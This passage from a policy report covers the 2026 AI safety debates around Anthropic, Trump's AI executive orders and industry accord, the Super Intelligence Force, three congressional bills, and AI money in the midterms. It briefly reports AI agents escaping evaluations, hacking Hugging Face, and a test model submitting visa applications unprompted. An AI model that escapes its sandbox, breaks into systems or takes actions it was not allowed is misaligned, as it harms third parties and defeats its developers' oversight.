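This answers the worry about losing the lead permanently, though some of the lead would still be lost. Irving also disputed that a promise to pause if others pause is always easier to win than an actual pause. Such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

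Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder whose gift pays for much of the Future of Life Institute's work, objected to Plan C on principle. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that Plan C recommends nearly the same thing as the openly nationalist view that America must win the race. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it first. The comparison leaves out the one real difference, that under Plan C the leaders stop before the end. But Plan C then depends entirely on companies stopping when they have the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic gave up its own written promise to pause before that promise had ever been tested.

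In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2026), judged Anthropic by its own beliefs. Soares was not confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others, but argued that anyone who takes on that responsibility has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation that seems to require it. Soares thought Anthropic's leaders had failed at this, and complained that Amodei had avoided a direct question on television about whether AI could kill everyone.

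### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, a danger the company warns about, while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories "a rare coalition", and it was. The heads of MIRI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI's American and global organisations signed, and so did Irving and Charbel. So did the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, along with open-source developers, the head of the Authors Guild and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The list passed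 1,000 names within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so the newsletter was reporting on its own campaign.)

The organisers made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises. They hold up unevenly.

The first complaint is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic's prospectus did tell investors about the danger, mentioning "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The complaint is therefore about building the technology at all, which is the question Alexander and Irving were arguing over.

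The second claim, that Anthropic weakened its safety promises, is true. The signatories' word "quietly" fits some smaller changes, but it is an unfair description of the largest one, because Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the pledge to pause.

The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047 before deciding that the bill was probably worth having, and it supported the California and Illinois laws that followed. The charge looks stronger at the federal level. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

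Anthropic argues that competition can work in favour of safety. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which it would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. There is some evidence for this, since rivals copied its safety framework and some built filters like its own. But copying also weakened safety frameworks when rivals loosened theirs in 2025, and Anthropic cited competition as a reason for loosening its own.

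Despite the statement, the share sale raised a record of more than $81 billion. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported, came twelve days after the statement, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, so the timing is weak evidence that the statement caused the pause. Irving had also proposed a broader pause that would have stopped work on more capable models.

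### What the disagreements turn on

Much of the disagreement is about how much time remains. Someone who expects superintelligence decades from now has time to train officials, build up testing bodies and wait for bipartisan laws. Green-Lowe thought that rules were worth having whether superintelligence came in 2027 or 2047, but his colleague argued that anyone expecting it within five years should not spend nearly everything on research. People who expect it soon can still disagree about strategy. Alexander and Soares both think the danger is near, but Alexander would back the careful companies and Soares would campaign against them. The less time there is, the more each side needs its one strategy to work, which probably explains some of the anger.

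Advocates also disagree about whether access requires silence. Access to legislators does not seem to require it. CAIP talked about catastrophe in hundreds of meetings and still got its edits accepted, and ControlAI's British campaign opens with extinction. The evidence suggests that access to ministries and companies does require it. The first published list of signatories to the statement against Anthropic includes nobody from GovAI, METR, RAND or the Horizon Institute, all of which depend on the cooperation of governments or companies, though people there may have disagreed with the statement. Charbel of CeSIA, who works with ministries, signed it, but CeSIA does not need Anthropic's permission to do its job.

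Whether advocates can steer public concern is harder to test. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thought her colleagues wrongly treated the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. She also thought the fear of overregulation was out of proportion, because a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to forget about it forever. She compared the worry to a man on fire refusing water in case he can never get warm again. The statement against Anthropic offers some support for her view. Its signatories included authors and climate campaigners, but its text covered only self-improving AI, loss of control and concentrated power. The Center for AI Safety could limit it to those subjects because people were signing a text that already existed. Voters choose their own subjects, and in November 2026 they acted most clearly on the building of local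 data centres, which has little to do with catastrophe. Leicht had warned about this kind of drift.

The evidence favours treating Anthropic as an ally on particular bills but not relying on its promises about its own conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Mowshowitz was more divided, allowing that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

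### Where money and people went

Reassessments take little effort to write, so budgets and careers are better evidence of what people came to believe. The former CAIP employee estimated in 2025 that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy. American tax law explains some of the imbalance. Donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and foundations and many donor funds cannot give to them at all, which the same writer thought closed off about 38 per cent of American giving. Even a foundation that Green-Lowe had convinced could not simply have moved its grants to these groups.

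Most of the money for pressure came by other routes. Super PACs on the safety and populist side had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by early November 2026, according to Gage. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described them as a major funding force. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, nearly as much as that total, though the nonprofit may not have spent it all on elections. The company, which the heads of several campaign groups denounced in November, was therefore also one of the biggest donors to the cause of regulating AI. It is less clear how much the foundations changed their own giving.

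Some well-known people changed jobs as well:

| Person | Earlier work | Work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher at Anthropic | Campaigning for a slowdown |
| Connor Leahy | Chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company | US director of ControlAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of the UK institute | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher at OpenAI | Co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks |
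| Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | Technical AI safety | Policy work at CeSIA |

Two of the five joined public campaigns, and none went to a company that builds frontier models. But the table leaves out people who quietly moved to such companies, because those who speak out are easier to find. Several people who helped shape or explain California's law now work for Anthropic or OpenAI. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company now has more than 5,000 staff.

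Many of those employees share the advocates' worries. By late July 2026, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic, had signed a public statement on pacing AI development. No campaign group has nearly that many staff, and ControlAI had at most 15 early that year.

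## Washington's return to oversight in 2026

President Trump ended the federal reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and his administration spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. By August 2026 it had a scheme for reviewing unreleased models itself, and in December it got six companies to set a date for hiring outside safety auditors. Both are voluntary for companies.

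### Mythos and the first agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

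Bullock dates the change in Washington to this announcement. Until then, in Bullock's account, the administration had dismissed worries about AI and national security and mostly tried to override state laws. On May 5, CAISI extended its testing agreements from two companies to five. Axios called this a sharp change from a policy of beating China by innovating quickly.

The White House also drafted an executive order, which Trump was due to sign in front of technology executives on May 21. He called the event off, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that he rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.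 Trump signed a weaker version privately on June 2. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with anyone else, and the final text cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

### What the June order requires

Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts duties only on federal agencies. Within 30 days they had to strengthen their own defences against hackers. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and get them patched. Within 60 days, by August 1, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had two more tasks, which matter more to AI developers:

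- **A classified test.** They had to develop a way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination.
- **A voluntary scheme.** A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

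Developers are not required to do any of this. Trump relied on his general authority as president and did not invoke the Defense Production Act, which had put penalties behind the 2023 reporting duty. The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Strictly, this means only that Trump was not creating such a requirement, and Congress still could, though Tech Policy Press reads it as a ban. The order's only threat of punishment is its instruction to the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

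Trump's threshold is better designed than Biden's in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do, as Sam Altman had preferred in 2023. Biden's depended on the computation used in training, which became a poor guide to a model's abilities. But Trump's threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not count. The test is also classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

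In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the result a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". It stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, where one might expect a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies in charge need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's testing therefore still depends on its agreements with the five companies. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, CAISI leads the evaluations under the agreements signed in May. Its remit also includes biological and chemical weapons, which the June order does not cover.

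Reactions to the order were mixed but mostly mild. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, one contributor thought the order spared developers from inventing their own risk management procedures, while another, Sara Ann Brackett, expected the clearinghouse to cause confusion.

### Escapes, a resignation and calls to slow down

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed similar escapes, both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

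On August 4 the White House met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. The White House announced its voluntary framework that week, but Coleman (2026) complained in *Coleman's AI Policy Update* that the review process was classified. The public knew that reviews would take place, but very little about how they worked or what would happen if a model did badly.

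On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and warned that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

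AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that this raised public attention further. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

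Congress reacted too. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By September 15, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing with Altman, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Neither senator sponsors any of the three bills that Transformer treated as serious contenders in December.

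### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House and issued two documents. One was an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), which is why officials now use the term for ordinary AI systems.

The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe what the companies promised:

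- to put "robust internal controls" in place;
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work;
- to set up a committee of the board of directors to read the reports of internal and external auditors.

American public companies already handle their accounts this way. But in accounting, a regulator can punish companies that break the rules, and auditors have detailed standards to apply. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of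 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only regulation and legal liability would reduce the risks.

Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump now told reporters that he saw little reason to cooperate with a country that was behind.

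Trump had suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord, but he instead created a task force under four officials, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. Under the task force's first decisions, described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the president's science advisers would write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael, an undersecretary of defence, would build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early.

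The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. But according to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and the accord does not let the Force impose penalties.

On December 3 the Force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

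- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so the accord could put auditors inside the largest companies a year sooner. But the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", which nobody had yet defined, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) noted. An auditor hired in December may therefore not know at first what to check.

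### Compared with Biden's order

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's measures, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers training, or planning to train, models above 10^26 operations | Developers whose models pass a secret hacking threshold, and the six signatories |
| Training plans | Compulsory report | No duty |
| Security of model weights | Compulsory report | No duty to report |
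| Large computing clusters | Compulsory report | No duty |
| Safety tests | Compulsory report on any tests the company ran | Voluntary access for government testers |
| Incidents | No duty | The Force expects prompt notice, and Michael is to build the reporting system |
| Outside audit | None | Promised, with an auditor due by December 31 |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Hacking in the June order, undefined "critical areas" in the accord |
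| Blocking a release | No power | No power in any published text |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None |

Biden's order required companies to share information with the government, but not to give officials access to their models. Under Trump, the government can test more models, but companies can refuse.

Companies may have less choice in practice than they do on paper. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before each release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. The British government's October remark about how its own institute got access to new models also supports this view. If it is right, the present system is stricter in practice than Biden's, though weaker in law. Under informal approval, a company that had to hold back a model would have no published standard to point to and no obvious way to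 appeal, and officials could treat its rivals differently without anyone outside knowing.

### The three bills

Congress could replace these arrangements with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the core of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, and two more members from each party backed it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The bill based developers' duties on their size, and those duties included risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill.

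Trahan published the revised version in November, and two rivals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how:

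| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican backers | None yet | None yet | One, Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government standards |
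| Models used only inside a company | | | Tested before use |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator can set them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Together these powers could stop a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI. They address the danger Coxon described more directly than anything in the accord.

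They identify delay as the weakness. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which would be July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. Staffing is also a problem, because CAISI is a small office and the bill would have it place skilled evaluators in several companies at once. Schiff's and Trahan's bills avoid this by using private verifiers, but nobody has yet written the standard those verifiers would apply. The accord's auditors will face that problem first, so their work could show Congress whether private verification works, if someone publishes the results.

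Schiff's licensing scheme is close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. No safety group could bring such a scheme close to a vote then, and the June order explicitly disclaims it.

### What caused the turn

The testing agreements of May and the June order came weeks after Mythos. They preceded the escape of OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation and the September surge in public attention, so those events can't have caused them. The order also deals with hacking, the ability that had made Mythos famous, and its "trusted partners" resemble the selected organisations to which Anthropic had given the model. Together, this is unusually good evidence that Mythos prompted the government to act. As in 2023, the government responded to a product after arguments had failed to persuade it, though this time the developer had itself drawn attention to the danger.

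The government could respond quickly because officials were already running a testing programme, and adding three companies to it took much less time than starting one would have. Probably the best argument for the insider strategy is that insiders built a testing body under Biden and kept it open under Trump, so it was ready when politicians wanted it. But the White House chose the NSA, which would have existed without their work, to decide which models were dangerous. Without CAISI, the government would probably still have reviewed models for hacking risks, but it would have had less experience with other dangers and fewer companies used to cooperating.

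Access also helped opponents of oversight. If the reports about Sacks are right, one well-placed critic got a signing cancelled within hours, and the review period shrank by two-thirds. Trump's explanation, that he did not want to endanger America's lead, is consistent with those reports, since Sacks may have made that argument to him.

Trump set the deadline for the August framework in June, before the escapes. The escapes gave the companies and officials more reason to take the framework seriously, but did not prompt it.

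The case that public alarm influenced Washington is strongest for September. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held three weeks after Coxon's posts, as aimed at "addressing Americans' fears about the technology". The accord's controls include protection against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which sounds like a response to the summer's escapes. Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the escapes and the company chiefs, and the Senate bill that Semafor reported two days after his posts must have been in preparation already. Still, no earlier warning had reached so many people so fast, and he had worked at both companies. By the test of access and pressure, resigning in public is an outsider's act, but his resignation carried weight because of what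 he had seen as an insider. No comparable evidence connects the accord with protest groups.

Worry about the midterms probably mattered too. They were five weeks away, and Trump spent part of the event on local opposition to data centres, promising that companies would give more money to schools or reduce energy costs. No participant has said that votes were the reason, though politicians seldom say so. The election itself had more influence on the later bills, because the Democrats' victory in the House made preemption harder to pass.

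When alarm was highest, it led to a pledge that was the weakest of the year's measures, and the companies could mostly meet it by extending what they already did. The pledge was broader than the June order, however, and put the question of controlling AI models back on the White House's agenda after the administration had dropped the issue in 2025. In the calmer spring, officials' concern about one specific ability had led to a working review process with deadlines for agencies.

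### How long it might last

Nearly everything the administration has done since April can be revoked. Trump or a successor can cancel the June order or disband the Force, CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and any company can leave the accord. Biden's reporting duty had a firmer legal basis than any of these but lasted less than 15 months.

Trump's measures face less political risk than Biden's order did. Trump revoked that order partly because it was Biden's, and a Republican successor would have no such reason to undo Trump's measures. Many Democrats want stricter rules, so they would be more likely to replace the measures than to scrap them. The more immediate risk is Trump himself, who cancelled his own order in May and signed it twelve days later.

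A statute would settle this, but Washington is divided, and any of the three bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. At the September event, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

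## The 2026 elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 tested the outsider strategy on a larger scale than protests and open letters had. AI companies, their investors and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, and people in dozens of towns voted directly on data centres. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates.

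### Who paid

The super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, has received $125 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026). It wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, traces its method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. The method is to build up a large fund, attack candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties.

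Public First started a few months later to counter it, and argues for binding safety rules. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic and gave about $24 million to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction is weak, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns.

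Outsiders cannot check this because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy, noting that Leading the Future's backers are public. But Leading the Future's spending is opaque too. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that the group's two party arms had hidden who made their ads by sending more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations with mail centres for addresses (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

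Two smaller groups with a populist message think the main problem is who controls AI, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. Guardrails Alliance draws on technology workers and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy launched the other group, Tomorrow Together, in September. It planned to spend $4 million against four House Republicans (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026) and $2.5 million against two Republican senators (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026).

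The two big networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future paid for an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First also tailored its ads to each party's voters. None of the ads Koltai cites as examples mentions AI, so a win for one of these candidates is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

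### What the spending totals count

Published totals run from about $50 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | White | Contributions by crypto and AI companies and people, before any spending |
| $250 million | White | Spending on races by crypto and AI super PACs together |
| $79 million | White | The AI super PACs' part of that, across 68 seats, to November 3 |
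| $72.3 million | Transformer, via Gage | Spending for or against candidates by AI-linked committees, to November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First only, in primaries only |

White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding contributions and spending together, because they are the same money at different stages. White (2026) gives a figure of $79 million in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, while Gage takes a figure of $72.3 million from Transformer. The two should be nearly equal, since both rest on federal filings. Transformer says in *About This Tracker* that its staff follow a "curated set" of committees, so the gap probably reflects which committees each publication treats as AI groups.

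According to Transformer's data, the safety and populist groups opposing the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry side spent $27.9 million. White sorts the money by party instead, and finds $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans.

### The Bores race

About a third of this money went into one Democratic primary, held on June 23 in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had become Leading the Future's main target. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports $19 million in spending for him, including money from other pro-safety super PACs.

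Bores finished second. Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent, helped by $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and promised much the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Safety advocates found some comfort in the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate. But Public First's millions arrived in the same months as the attacks, so the backlash alone does not explain his rise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought both sides had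 failed. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Kovacevich also thought such spending is aimed more at other politicians than at voters. Leading the Future wanted legislators to believe that they would be punished for regulating AI without the industry's consent. Bores's defeat was weak evidence of that, because a co-sponsor of the same law won the seat. Despite the $27 million spent, the district would have sent a supporter of AI regulation to Congress whichever of the two won.

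The networks then pulled back. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

In races outside safe seats, most candidates backed by AI money did as well or as badly as their party:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
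|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) won | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won; Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |
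| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | None | Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa) and Roger Marshall (Kansas) lost |

Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, which is broadly right, with two qualifications. Moskowitz, its one notable winner, beat a Republican whom Public First had backed. And according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, the $509,000 it spent on Buckhout went into her primary. Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

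Many candidates backed by Leading the Future won safe seats, which is little evidence that its spending mattered. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted during the early primaries that the group's money went to candidates who were well ahead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes tech super PACs as undefeated in races they were always going to win.

Wiener's victory matters most for AI policy. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and he reached Congress despite opposition from much of the industry. Public First helped, but he also had years of local support.

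The populist groups had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. The combined tally of "11 for 11" counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so ten different candidates lost.

### Money, message or the wave

Nine of those ten were Republicans, and their party lost heavily in 2026. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), at least seven Senate seats and five governorships.

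As a rough measure of how much the wave explains, guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 16 of the 17 candidates in the table above. The exception, Ricketts, faced an independent. Knowing which network funded a candidate barely improves the guess. Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but its results still split along party lines.

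The tenth populist target, Jimmy Gomez, whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in California, is a Democrat, so his result is harder to attribute to the wave. One race is too little evidence for a conclusion, but more results like it would show that the money was having an effect.

Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to support Husted and oppose his Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, but Brown won by about five points. The populists spent far less on ads, and Brown's message may have mattered more. His ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and by August the Senate Republicans' campaign committee was reportedly describing data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Republican strategists had no reason to flatter Brown's ads, so this is better evidence that the message worked than anything the winning groups said afterwards.

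However, Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so attacking them no longer set anyone apart. This fits Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals. Another possible explanation is that campaigns in trouble were more willing to try a new issue. Democrats with a hard line on data centres took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but they might have won on the Democratic wave alone.

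### Data centres on the ballot

Local referendums avoid some of these problems because people vote on the question itself. Voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures that the elections site Ballotpedia counted across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for large projects.

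The pollster Alex Lundry counted 47 ballot measures, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them (Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*). Lundry's list, presented in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), draws on county election offices and local reporting. It includes some measures that do not mention data centres, such as rules requiring a public vote on big developments. Across all 47 measures, about 260,000 people voted and 73 per cent chose the side favouring restrictions.

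Restrictions won by larger margins when the question was more concrete, averaging 79 per cent of the vote on specific projects and 51 per cent on measures that only set a procedure. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. This pattern fits worries about noise, land and water better than worries about what AI might do to the world, which would give people little reason to mind a nearby data centre more than a distant one.

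The opposition was also bipartisan. In the CBS exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican.

### Whether AI decided votes

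Pollsters got very different answers depending on how they asked.

| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
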